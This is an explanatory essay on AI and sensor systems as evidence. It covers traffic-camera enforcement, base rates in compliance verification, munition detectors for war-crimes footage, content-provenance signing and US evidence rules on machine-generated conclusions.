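# AI systems as witnesses: documenting conduct and verifying compliance with laws and agreements

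## What it means for a machine to be a witness

A machine witness is a system of sensors and software whose output someone offers as evidence of what a person, company or state did. Examples include speed cameras, seismometers that register underground explosions, satellites that track fishing boats, and cameras that run unattended inside nuclear plants. The monitored party is the person, company or state whose conduct is in question, and the verifier is the court, agency, state or organisation that wants to know whether that party complied with a law or agreement.

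Courts have dealt with such devices for well over a century. Andrea Roth's 2017 Yale Law Journal article, *Machine Testimony*, traces them from nineteenth-century thermometers and photographs through the Drunk-O-Meter, a 1938 breath test, to programs that interpret DNA. A human operator did the Drunk-O-Meter's arithmetic, but its successors print a result without showing how they calculated it. AI's workings are even harder to see, because a model trained on examples identifies a phone in a photograph by rules that no programmer wrote. AI can also review more material than any human staff could.

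### From event to finding

Traffic cameras in Queensland, Australia, illustrate the steps between an event and a finding. A roadside camera (the sensor) photographs passing cars, and the system stores the images (the record). Image-recognition software then checks them for a phone in use or an unfastened seatbelt (the AI analysis). People at the company that owns the cameras review the images the software flags, and staff at the state's revenue office review them again (the human review). The last step is the decision whether to issue a fine.

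The volumes explain why the software is there. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) counts 208.4 million AI assessments in 2024, of which the software passed 2.7 million to the human reviewers and discarded the other 98.7%. At the end of the chain stood 114,000 fines, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. So roughly one in 24 of the flagged assessments led to a fine. (The ratio is loose, since one photograph can produce two assessments.)

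A camera like this can play four roles, depending on how much people leave to it. It is an observer when its photograph is the only account of what happened inside the car, and a sorter when its software picks images for people to judge. In Queensland it is both. If a prosecutor offered the software's reading to a magistrate as proof that the blurred object was a phone, the software would be an expert. If fines went out without anyone reviewing them, it would be the judge of compliance. Dutch parking enforcement, which uses camera cars and an automated fining system, comes close to that. OECD's *Dutch AI-Powered Parking Scanners Issue Hundreds of Thousands of Wrongful Fines* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found more than 10% of the fines unjust because the software could not assess the real-world context.

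The machine's role determines who bears the consequences of a mistake. When a sorter flags an innocent driver, a reviewer loses a few seconds, whereas when a judge does it, the driver loses money and has to fight to get it back. Offences that the sorter wrongly discards are harder to notice because they never reach a reviewer.

### How a machine differs from a human witness

A human witness takes an oath, faces the person she accuses and answers the other side's questions. Lawyers justify these safeguards as protection against four problems: the witness may lie, speak ambiguously, forget, or have misperceived the event. An oath has no effect on a camera. Roth thinks some courts are mistaken to treat machine output as just physical evidence, like a bloodstained knife. Jurors can examine a knife and judge it for themselves, but they have to rely on the process that turned satellite signals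 into a marker on a map because they cannot see it. The source's credibility therefore matters much as a person's would.

A machine's credibility matters in court when its own processing produces the claim. It does not matter for an email server, which passes on what a person wrote, or for a magnifying glass, which helps a person to see.

Roth calls the things that can go wrong inside a machine source "black box dangers" and sorts them into falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error. An example of falsehood by design is Volkswagen engineers programming diesel cars to report misleading emissions during pollution tests. A device is inarticulate when it measures properly but its output misleads the reader, as when a dying battery makes the eights on a digital thermometer look like sixes, or when someone hangs the thermometer in front of an air duct and presents the reading as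 the temperature of the room. Analytical error covers the other dangers. For example, a breath tester can mistake alcohol left in the mouth for alcohol from the lungs, and a model trained on too few examples can pick up a pattern that does not exist outside them.

Roth argues that calling the programmer to testify would not help, because someone who writes software to record events has not witnessed them, and with machine learning the programmer often cannot predict the output. The expert who presents the printout may not help either if he can only read it aloud. Roth thinks the idea of machine credibility is worth having if it helps juries get the facts right. She regards the objection that machines do not think, and so cannot be judged credible or not, as beside the point.

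She would replace cross-examination mostly with testing. The other side could run the system on different inputs, examine its code, or demand the results of earlier runs. Welton (2024) argues similarly against judges who have called confronting a machine impossible or impractical.

Machines are also easier to test than people. An engineer can test a camera on a set of images whose contents are known and count its mistakes, but nobody can test an eyewitness on ten thousand robberies. The resulting error rate is only as reliable as the test, though. Roth notes that developers often validate their systems under idealised conditions and that users then use them for the hard cases. Laboratories, for example, give DNA software the degraded, mixed samples that human analysts find too difficult. Some outputs also have no correct answer to compare them with. A program may report how many times more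 likely a suspect is than a stranger to have left a trace, but no true value exists for that number.

Machine errors also repeat. A flaw in a model turns up on every road where the police install it, while an officer who misjudges a gesture makes one mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *AI falsely accuses, fines artificial intelligence expert of using phone while driving* recounts that a police camera in the Netherlands flagged Tim Hansenn for using a phone at the wheel when he was scratching his head. Hansenn, who works with AI, guessed that the software treats any hand held near the head as holding a phone, according to the AI Incident Database. It is only a guess, but in July 2025 another Dutch driver got a fine for holding an ice pack to her cheek on her way home from the dentist, as PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025) reports.

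### Genuine, unaltered and still wrong

Authenticating a record means showing that it is what its owner says it is and that nobody has altered it. A method's reliability is a separate matter, and refers to how often the method gives the right answer under the conditions in which people use it. The photograph of Hansenn was authentic and showed him in his car on that day, but the software's finding from it was false.

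A system can be unreliable by reporting violations that did not happen (false alarms) or by failing to report real ones (misses). Designers can usually reduce one type of error by changing the threshold for flagging a violation, but this increases the other. A single figure for "accuracy" is therefore of little use in judging a system's reliability.

Authentication usually rests on a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Ordinary administrative failures can break that chain. In *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit*, Damion Smy describes an official report on another Australian camera programme that found poor record-keeping and privacy breaches in the storage of images. Cryptography can do part of the record-keeping. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters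 the file, even by one pixel. The same method works for software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes in a report on arms control that inspectors keep hashes of the software in military systems such as drones, so that they can later tell whether the owner has replaced code they had approved.

A hash protects a file only from the moment somebody computes it. In spoofing, the monitored party feeds false signals to the sensor or its software before that point, so the system accurately records something untrue. The file is then genuine, the custody log is complete and the hash is correct, so checking them will not expose the fraud. The verifier has to find it some other way, for instance with a sensor of a different type.

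### Two parties with reason to be suspicious

The verifier worries about false data because the equipment it depends on is often on the monitored party's premises, uses that party's electricity and sends readings over that party's network.

The monitored party's fears are just as reasonable. A camera that can confirm compliance can also record a factory's trade secrets or the layout of a military base. The monitored party may also fear that an accuser will invent evidence or keep looking until something supports the accusation. Roth describes a murder case in Potsdam, New York, in which police suspected a former college soccer coach, Nick Hillary. A program called TrueAllele analysed a DNA mixture from under the victim's fingernail and found no statistical support for a match with him. A new district attorney had the data run through a rival program, STRmix, which favoured Hillary as a contributor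 over someone picked at random by a factor of 300,000. According to Roth, the prosecutor went looking for a system that would include the suspect. The judge excluded the STRmix result, and Hillary was acquitted at trial. A government facing inspectors from a hostile state will fear similar treatment, and it will have no judge to appeal to.

These fears conflict because whatever reassures the verifier tends to expose the monitored party. Ben Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that software can ease the conflict. Human inspectors can't be made to forget what they see, but both sides can read a program in advance to check that it will release only an agreed result. Information barriers in nuclear inspections work on this principle. A party can also bind itself to a record without revealing it by handing over a hash of the record in advance, which is called a commitment. Harack adds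 that the verifier may have secrets to keep as well, because a monitored party that knows the test in detail can prepare for it and break the rule elsewhere. He concedes that both sides must also trust the hardware that runs the program, and he doubts that today's commercial protections would hold against a determined great power.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 sites and 10 of them are in violation. The base rate, the share of real violations among all the cases examined, is then 0.1%. If a monitoring system catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant sites, it will flag on average 9.5 of the 10 violators and about 200 of the 9,990 compliant sites. Only about 4.5% of the roughly 209 alarms will be true.

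In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of violations that the system detects and *f* the share of compliant sites that it flags, the proportion of true alarms is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If 1,000 of the 10,000 sites had been in violation, 84% of the same system's alarms would have been correct. An error rate therefore means little unless we know how common violations are. In arms control, violations may be very rare, and nobody knows their frequency with any precision.

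The obvious remedy is to check the flagged sites again. A second check with the same error rates keeps about 9 of the 9.5 true alarms and only 4 of the 200 false ones, so 69% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the two checks together miss one violator in ten, up from one in twenty with a single check. The calculation also assumes that the second check errs independently of the first. Suppose instead that a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that produces the same error in both checks every time, such as a type of harmless building that looks like a forbidden one from above.

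| | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| Second check, independent errors | 9.0 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Second check, a tenth of false alarms always repeat | 9.0 | 23.6 | 28% |
| Second check, identical errors | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |

Even this modest overlap removes most of the gain. The Thaiger's *Dutchman fined 14,000 baht by AI for scratching head whilst driving* reports that a human reviewer had confirmed Hansenn's fine, but the reviewer was looking at the same misleading photograph. A check that uses other evidence, such as a visit to the site, is far more useful than another look at the same image. Roth suggests requiring a second opinion from another machine in some criminal cases. TrueAllele and STRmix disagreed about Hillary, so they at least did not share all their errors.

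In 2003 a US National Research Council committee examined the polygraph, or lie detector, which federal agencies were using to screen employees for spies. Its report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, gives a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence gave reason to expect. If the test is set to catch 8 of the spies, it fails 1,606 people, 1,598 of them loyal. A setting that protects loyal employees reduces the failures to 41 and classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening. It said that if agencies used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never by itself to action against an employee. Doctors can use imperfect screening tests partly because they have better follow-up tests, but there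 was none for the polygraph.

The committee also worried that its accuracy estimates came from people with no training in beating the test, whereas a serious spy has the motive and the means to learn how. The 95% figure does not reflect this difference. The same problem affects any system whose developers measured its misses on violators who were not trying to hide.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a machine witness therefore has four questions to ask. First, how reliable is it, judged by its false alarms and misses in the field at the actual base rate? Second, could a monitored party that understands the system spoof it, and how hard would that be? Third, who has had custody of the record since the sensor made it, and could an outsider show that nobody changed it? Fourth, will the monitored parties accept a finding against them, or at least fail to persuade everyone else that the machine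 was wrong?

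## War crimes videos searched by computer vision

Much of the visual evidence from the wars in Syria, Yemen and Ukraine comes from the phones of people who happened to be there. War crimes investigators can't control what these people film. They usually get the footage through social media platforms, and by then it has often lost the data showing when and where it was filmed. AI is mainly used to find the few relevant clips among millions.

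Suppose a man in a shelled Ukrainian town films a finned metal cylinder stuck in his garden and posts the clip on Telegram. The cylinder is a submunition, one of the small bombs that a cluster munition scatters over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people long afterwards. For the clip to help convict anyone, somebody has to save it, find it, work out what it shows and persuade a court that it is genuine.

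### From a phone to an archive

The clip may not stay online for long. The Tor Project's *Preserving evidence* lists the usual ways phone footage disappears: someone confiscates the phone, the platform removes the post, or the company changes its moderation policy. Mnemonic, a charity that grew out of the Syrian Archive, tries to copy such material before it disappears. Exposing the Invisible's *Investigating Visual Media Conflict and Power* describes how Mnemonic scrapes footage from the internet, preserves it, and adds the context that makes it searchable. Mnemonic does this for Yemen and Sudan as well as Syria.

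An archivist saves the video and its web page, including the address, the uploader's name and the posting date. Software then computes a hash of the file.

A hash alone doesn't show when the archivist made it, and a dishonest archivist could alter the video and hash it again. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes a file format that deals with this. It stores a hash of every item on the saved page, and the archivist can add a digital signature that identifies her and a trusted timestamp for the capture.

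Platforms often compress uploads and delete their metadata (the time, place and device details that a phone writes into a file), so the clip may have changed before the archivist downloaded it. If it did, its hash won't match that of the original on the man's phone, even if nobody tampered with either file.

### Training a detector without photographs

The Syrian Archive holds over 3 million videos, or about 10 billion frames, according to Ars Electronica's *VFRAME*. At 30 frames a second, one person would need more than ten years to watch them all nonstop. VFRAME, a project that the artist Adam Harvey founded in 2017, builds open-source software to search such collections for weapons. In a 2022 pilot with Mnemonic, the software detected the RBK-250, a cluster bomb dropped from aircraft, in more than 1,000 videos, or about one in 3,000.

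The software is an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around anything resembling its target and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers usually train one on thousands of labelled photographs, which don't exist for most munitions. In *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, Harvey and LeBrun describe how they built a detector for the 9N235 and the nearly identical 9N210, submunitions common in Ukraine. They could find only hundreds of photographs online, many of them duplicates, which was too few to train and test it.

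VFRAME and Tech 4 Tracing, a non-profit group of arms control specialists, made their own images of a submunition. In 2022 they visited a military bomb disposal centre in Europe and took about 200 photographs of one, emptied of explosive, as it turned on a turntable. Software used these to reconstruct a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre. The team then rendered more than 10,000 scenes containing the model, varying the light, dirt, damage and camera lens. Because the software had placed the object in each scene, it could label the images automatically.

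A detector trained on rendered images can learn the look of computer graphics along with the look of the munition. If the test images come from the same renderer, the detector will score well in testing but perform poorly on real footage. So the team also 3D-printed plastic replicas, finished them to look like metal, and photographed them outdoors. Harvey and LeBrun publish a picture of a replica beside one of a real submunition, both muddy and lying in a wet forest, and the two are hard to tell apart.

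For the test they used photographs and video frames only, with no renderings.

| Source of the test images | Submunitions shown |
|---|---|
| Replicas and real ones together | 722 |
| Replicas only | 606 |
| Real ones, explosive removed | 727 |
| Social media | 44 |
| Total | 2,099 |

The detector found 2,076 of the 2,099, missed 23, and raised 63 false alarms. Its recall, the share of the submunitions present that it found, was therefore 98.9%. Its precision, the share of its detections that were right, was 97.1%. Developers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* in a single figure, the F1 score, which is

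2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

and here comes to 0.98. All these figures apply at a confidence threshold of 0.641. With the threshold close to zero the detector would miss less, but only about a fifth of its detections would be right.

### What a score of 0.98 leaves open

Only 44 of the 2,099 test cases, about 2%, came from social media, where investigators would use the detector. If all 23 misses had fallen among those 44, overall recall would still be 98.9%, but recall on social media images would be 48%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published totals don't rule it out, and outsiders can't check because the test set is private.

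Harvey and LeBrun acknowledge that without shared test sets developers can "too easily claim high success rates", and they are working towards an independent committee that would certify them. They withhold their own images because field photographs can reveal sensitive locations and realistic pictures of fake munitions could serve as disinformation.

Experiments with landmines show how much performance can drop on new images. Researchers at Binghamton University trained a detector to spot the PFM-1, a small plastic mine, in pictures taken by drones. One of them told R&D World that testing on a separate collection of images gives a better idea of performance in the field. Red Sky Alliance's *Detecting Plastic Butterfly Landmines from the Air* reports that on such images the detector found only 14 to 24% of the mines (its recall), though 74 to 80% of its alarms were correct (its precision).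 It was also slightly better at recognising replicas than real mines, which is a reason for caution about any test that includes many replicas. A small mine seen from the air is a harder target than a submunition filmed from a few steps away, so VFRAME's detector may well do better on new images.

Real images, where they exist, are also better for training than synthetic ones. In *Evaluating Object Detection Neural Networks for Landmine Detection* (2026), a detector trained on 1,000 real photographs scored 0.983 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The best detector trained on synthetic images scored 0.936, with ten times as many images. That gap is small enough that synthetic images are still worth using when there are too few real ones to train a detector.

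Because so few videos show the munition, false alarms are a bigger problem in an archive than in a test. A detector that found every RBK-250 in the Syrian Archive but wrongly flagged 1% of the other videos would produce about 30,000 false alarms and 1,000 true ones. Even an error rate of one frame in a million would give 10,000 false detections across 10 billion frames. Harvey and LeBrun suggest that investigators review the highest-confidence matches first and the weaker ones when time permits.

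Missed videos are harder to count, since nobody has watched all 3 million. Reviewers could check a random sample of the videos the software rejected, but if it had missed another 1,000 videos of the RBK-250, they would have to watch about 3,000 to expect to find one. The pilot is good evidence that the bomb appears often in the archive, but it doesn't give a reliable count. There may also be fewer bombs than videos, because several people may film one bomb and many more may repost the clip.

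VFRAME chose not to detect 9N235s that have lost their nose and fins. Only a metal tube remains, and detecting such tubes would cause too many false alarms from scrap metal.

Experts therefore still check each detection. The research foundation Nesta concluded the same after testing a detector for British-made cluster munitions on footage of airstrikes. The detector saved time, but its precision was still unclear and experts had to verify what it flagged. A specialist looks for evidence the detector doesn't use, such as markings, how the object struck the ground, and damage nearby. The Open Source Munitions Portal, a public library of identified weapons, says technical specialists review its pictures in several stages.

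Human review also guards against a simple form of spoofing. VFRAME trained its detector on plastic replicas and counts detecting one as a success. Anyone with a 3D printer could therefore make a fake submunition, cover it in mud and leave it in a garden, and the detector would flag it.

Even a correct identification does not prove that a particular army committed a war crime. Both armies in Ukraine have rockets that carry these submunitions, so finding one does not show who fired it. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has joined the convention that bans cluster munitions, so a prosecutor has to show that the attack was unlawful for some other reason, usually because it was indiscriminate. Mali has joined the convention, so the type of weapon was already a large part of the accusation when Bellingcat, a group that investigates with publicly available material, reported in May 2026 that Russian-made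 bomblets had turned up in a Malian village after the army announced airstrikes there.

### Ranking posts and finding covered cameras

Investigators also use AI to search text. Between February 2022 and September 2025, Bellingcat's staff and volunteers collected and located more than 2,500 incidents of civilian harm in Ukraine. Bellingcat's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm* (2026) introduces a model, tested during that work, that ranks Telegram posts by how likely they are to contain such an incident. The model estimates this likelihood from a post's language, and analysts then verify the top-ranked posts, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university. Keyword searches are bad at finding these posts because people use slang and make typing errors. The ranking also spares analysts some gruesome, irrelevant material.

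A ranking has no fixed threshold, so what analysts miss depends on how far down the list they read. An attack described in an unusual way may rank 40,000th, where nobody will see it.

HRDAG's *Using Machine Learning to Help Human Rights Investigators Sift Massive Datasets* describes a similar search of phone messages from people who had committed a crime. The group, which analyses data on human rights abuses, built a model to pick out the relevant messages among hundreds of thousands.

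Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of such a search. It describes how the organisation examined prosecutors' files on a police raid that killed 122 people, including five police officers, in two poor neighbourhoods of Rio de Janeiro on 28 October 2025. The files included roughly 4,000 hours of body camera footage, which would have taken about half a year to play without a break. Software synchronised the recordings from nearly 500 officers, mapped where each had been, and scanned for gunshots and signs of tampering.

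Researchers first trained a model to detect when a camera kept recording with its lens covered. It missed an officer who picked the lock of someone's home, took off his camera and left it unattended for over an hour, with the lens uncovered. The researchers then trained a second model to find scenes that stay the same for a long time. In the end they documented more than 250 obstructions, often during arrests, shootouts or searches of homes.

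Each model found the type of evasion its designers had anticipated. The footage could still contain a third type, so 250 is best read as a minimum. Software also cannot find what the police never recorded. Only 23% of the officers wore cameras that day, and the researchers found no killing on film.

### The Berkeley Protocol, step by step

How an analyst handles the clip from the garden after finding it affects how a court will assess it. The standard guidance is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley published in 2020. It has no legal force, but it gives investigators and judges a common idea of good practice. It divides an investigation into six steps.

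1. Searching. The investigator plans her online searches and keeps a record of what she did.
2. Preliminary assessment. She decides whether the clip is relevant and plausible, how soon it might disappear, and whether she can store it safely.
3. Collection. She saves the web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, the video file, any metadata, and context such as the comments. She also records who collected it, when and with what equipment, and computes a hash.
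4. Preservation. She stores one copy that nobody touches, makes working copies for analysis, and logs everyone who handles the evidence.
5. Verification. She examines the source (who posted the clip, and whether that person could have filmed it), the file (signs of editing) and the content (whether buildings, shadows and weather fit the claimed place and time).
6. Analysis. She works out what the clip adds to the other evidence and what remains uncertain.

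A detector can help with the first step or the last. It should run on a working copy, and the log should record the model version and the threshold. The defence could then repeat the search, which is close to the testing Roth proposes in place of cross-examination.

Bellingcat (2022) and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers, wrote a more detailed manual for investigations meant to stand up in court. They tested the method on airstrikes in Yemen and then in a mock hearing with senior British barristers (GLAN, *The Justice & Accountability Unit*). Its successors now supply prosecutors with evidence. In 2025, according to the same GLAN source, the partners submitted more than 240 verified incidents connected with the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam to Ukraine's Prosecutor General.

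Armies often fall well short of this standard. *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* (Wells, 2025) explains that soldiers may have only five to ten minutes at a site and that their first concerns are the mission and their own safety. They may not record exactly where they found an object or who picked it up. The material is also nearly always classified, so the officials who hold it can refuse to share it. Courts have still convicted people on such evidence, from the Nuremberg trials onwards, though a gap in the chain of custody gives judges a reason to trust an item less and sometimes to exclude it.

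### Footage from a capture app

The weakest part of the chain is the time between filming and download, which some organisations try to eliminate. eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app that the International Bar Association launched in 2015, replaces the phone's ordinary camera. While the user films, the app records the time and uses GPS, nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks to record the location. It immediately hashes the footage and stores it in an encrypted gallery, where the user can't edit it. The user then sends the footage to a secure server, where the organisation's staff control access to it.

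| | Clip found on social media | Clip from a capture app |
|---|---|---|
| First hash | When an archivist downloads it | When the witness films it |
| Time and place | Analysts infer them from the content | The app records them |
| File | Often a compressed copy without metadata | The original |
| Supply | Millions of clips | Only from people who already had the app |

In 2018, a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity after prosecutors presented photographs that investigators had taken with the app.

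Such apps have not replaced searches of social media, for the reason given in the last row of the table. A man who finds a bomblet in his garden films it with whatever is on his phone. The apps suit trained investigators who return to a site much better than they suit bystanders during an attack. The data that make the footage credible can also endanger the person who filmed it if the wrong person can see who that was, as the Tor Project warns.

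An app also can't verify that the scene in front of the lens is real. It would certify the time and place of footage showing a plastic replica. Someone could also feed the phone a false GPS position, as some ships' crews do with their trackers, though that position would have to match the phone masts and Wi-Fi networks the phone detects.

### Fakes, and real footage called fake

People were fabricating war footage before AI made it easy. In 2014 millions watched a video of a Syrian boy who seemed to dodge sniper fire to rescue a girl. A Norwegian director had shot it in Malta with actors. An archivist who downloaded and hashed the video that week could later show that the file was unaltered, but not that the rescue had happened. Image generators have since removed the need for a film crew. Malachy Browne, who helped found the visual investigations team at the New York Times, says in the Reuters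 Institute's *New York Times’s Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations* that checking pictures and sound will become "extremely challenging".

A convincing fake could lead to a false accusation. The possibility of fakes also helps the guilty, who can dismiss real footage as fake. When pictures of dead civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha appeared in April 2022, Russia's defence ministry called them a provocation staged after its troops had left. Satellite images taken in March, when Russian forces still held the town, showed bodies in the same street.

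The Bucha case depended on a second source that the photographers did not control. Checking footage against independent sources remains the best defence against fakes, because a forger has to make the clip agree with satellite images, weather records, other people's videos and witness accounts. It works less well for events that only one person filmed. Analysts also need time to make these checks, and a fake can now be made in minutes.

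Camera makers offer a technical remedy, the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash of each picture and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the camera. Editing software can add signed entries for later changes. Anyone can then check that the picture came from a certified camera and see any recorded edits.

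Nikon added the system to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, a photographer bypassed it using the camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots in one. He could load a picture that the camera had not taken, blend it with a new exposure, and get a valid signature on the result. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers lost their proof too. The fault was in an ordinary camera feature that could pass an outside picture to the signing software, not in the cryptography.

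A similar failure occurred in 2010 and 2011, when the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted the signing keys from Canon's and Nikon's earlier authentication systems and used them to certify doctored photographs. Even a camera that works correctly will sign a photograph of a doctored image shown on a screen.

Signatures are useful because they make forgery harder, but courts may come to treat unsigned pictures as suspect. That would be a problem because most people in war zones have no camera that signs its footage, and platforms often strip signatures along with other metadata. The clip from the garden would arrive unsigned for one of these reasons.

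### What international courts have done

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no special test for digital evidence. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets judges weigh how much an item proves against any harm it might do to a fair trial. They often admit material and decide how much weight to give it at the end of the trial, when they consider it with the rest of the evidence.

The International Criminal Court relied on social media footage in August 2017 when it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of 33 murders. Nearly all the evidence came from social media posts, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes*. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Al-Werfalli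 was killed in 2021 before any trial, so judges never decided whether the videos met the higher standard.

In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi of attacking mausoleums in Timbuktu. The prosecution's evidence included videos of the destruction and satellite images from before and after. He had pleaded guilty, so nobody had much reason to dispute that evidence.

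A Dutch murder trial was a harder test. Photographs and videos posted online appeared to show the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Russia's defence ministry said in 2018 that some of the footage was fake. The District Court of The Hague nevertheless used such images when it convicted three men in their absence in 2022. The court could compare the images with intercepted phone calls and data from phone masts. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down the plane.

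The ICC prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes committed by digital means in December 2025, after releasing a draft in March. The policy gives the court no new jurisdiction, as Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* notes. In it, the office acknowledges that collecting, authenticating and preserving digital evidence raises particular problems, and commits to improving its technical skills, according to the American Society of International Law. The policy also covers offences against the administration of justice. Under the Rome Statute these include knowingly presenting forged evidence, so a party that knowingly submits a fabricated atrocity video could be prosecuted.

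None of these decisions depended on an AI model's report, and no international judgment appears to have done so yet. In nearly all the work described above, AI finds evidence and people then present it. If VFRAME's detector leads an analyst to the clip from the garden and a weapons specialist identifies the object, the judges see the clip and hear the specialist. The detector is a sorter, in the sense used for the Queensland cameras, and its false alarms no longer matter because someone has removed them.

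Videos that the software misses can matter to the accused. The Rome Statute obliges the prosecutor to look for evidence of innocence as carefully as for evidence of guilt. A team that trains detectors only for one army's weapons will find that army's attacks and overlook the other's, even if every clip it presents is genuine. Defence lawyers therefore have a reason to ask what the software searched for and to run searches of their own.

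The misses also matter when investigators draw conclusions from a whole collection. Human Rights Watch can prove each of the 250 obstructions it reported by playing the recording, but no single clip can prove its finding that the footage it reviewed shows no killing. The reliability of that finding depends on how the researchers and their software searched.

If a prosecutor offers the model's output as proof, for example by telling the judges that software identified a blurred object as a 9N235 with a confidence of 0.97, that output serves as expert evidence. Judges would need to know how often detections with that score are correct on footage of similar quality, because the score is not the probability that the object is a 9N235. They would also need to know the version of the model, and the defence would need a chance to run it on other images. VFRAME's private test set is defensible in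 a tool for finding leads, but it would be a serious obstacle to using the tool's output as proof.

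## Machine evidence in United States courts

The US federal courts have no specific rule of evidence for conclusions generated by machines. If a prosecutor offered a detector's identification of a blurred object as evidence, the judge would have to apply rules written for documents and human experts. Since 2023, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has been considering whether those rules are adequate. Its draft Rule 707 would have held machine-generated conclusions to the same standards as expert testimony. The draft has stalled, and critics disagree about whether it did too much or too little.

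### The rules already in force

To authenticate an item under Rule 901, the side offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what that side says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), that side can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a computer's output in writing, so nobody has to come to court to authenticate it.

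Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, wanted to replace "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) with "valid" and "reliable". *The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence* (Losey, 2024) recounts that they explained the change with the example of a broken watch, which is accurate twice a day but useless for telling the time.

Experts face a much stricter test. Under Rule 702 the side calling an expert must persuade the judge that each of four things is more likely true than not:

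1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The expert has applied those methods reliably to this case.

An expert who relies on AI has to satisfy Rule 702 for the AI as well, but the rule does not clearly apply when there is no expert. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, gives the example of facial recognition, where a witness who merely "pressed the button" can tell the court what the program printed without knowing how it works (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

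Some state courts have refused AI output even when an expert presented it. In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case, the defence's expert used AI software to sharpen a phone video, and the judge excluded the sharpened version. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York expert used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check a damages calculation. The judge typed a similar question into three computers and got three slightly different answers. Both courts found that specialists did not generally accept the method. Papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) cite both cases.

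### Nobody to cross-examine

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude much of it because the other side cannot question the speaker. Furman's report concludes that the hearsay rule probably does not cover AI output, since the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. On that view, a neighbour's remark that the shot came from the alley may be inadmissible as hearsay, but a program's marker on the same alley would not be hearsay. A federal appeals court took this view of an automatic Google Earth marker in 2015, in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*. It said that concerns about machine error belonged under authentication, which has a low standard.

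The Sixth Amendment gives a person accused of a crime the right to confront the witnesses against him, and courts have generally taken "witnesses" to mean people. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert may not pass on to the jury what an absent analyst wrote about a drug test. Lower courts disagree about whether the expert may still rely on the analyst's report without disclosing it, though according to Furman most seem to think the expert may not. A laboratory that replaced the analyst with software might avoid the problem altogether. On the usual reading of the amendment, the accused has a right to question fewer people when a company automates more of the work.

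Access to source code is one substitute for questioning. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's laboratory to show a defence expert the code of its DNA program, and the expert found that the program dropped data from some calculations without notifying users. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered similar access to TrueAllele, the program that had found no statistical support for a match with Hillary. Companies usually object that their code is a trade secret, and judges can respond by restricting who sees it. The code of a trained model reveals much less, because the model's output depends mostly on the training data and the numbers learned from them. A defence expert would learn more by running the model on new inputs.

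### What Rule 707 would have required

The committee published its draft for comment in August 2025. The draft would have required "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments. A thermometer would clearly qualify and a DNA program would not, but the status of a modern breath tester could be disputed, because it is a small device that contains a lot of software.

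Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* quotes Furman as saying of the draft rule, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved". The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it. The committee then held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

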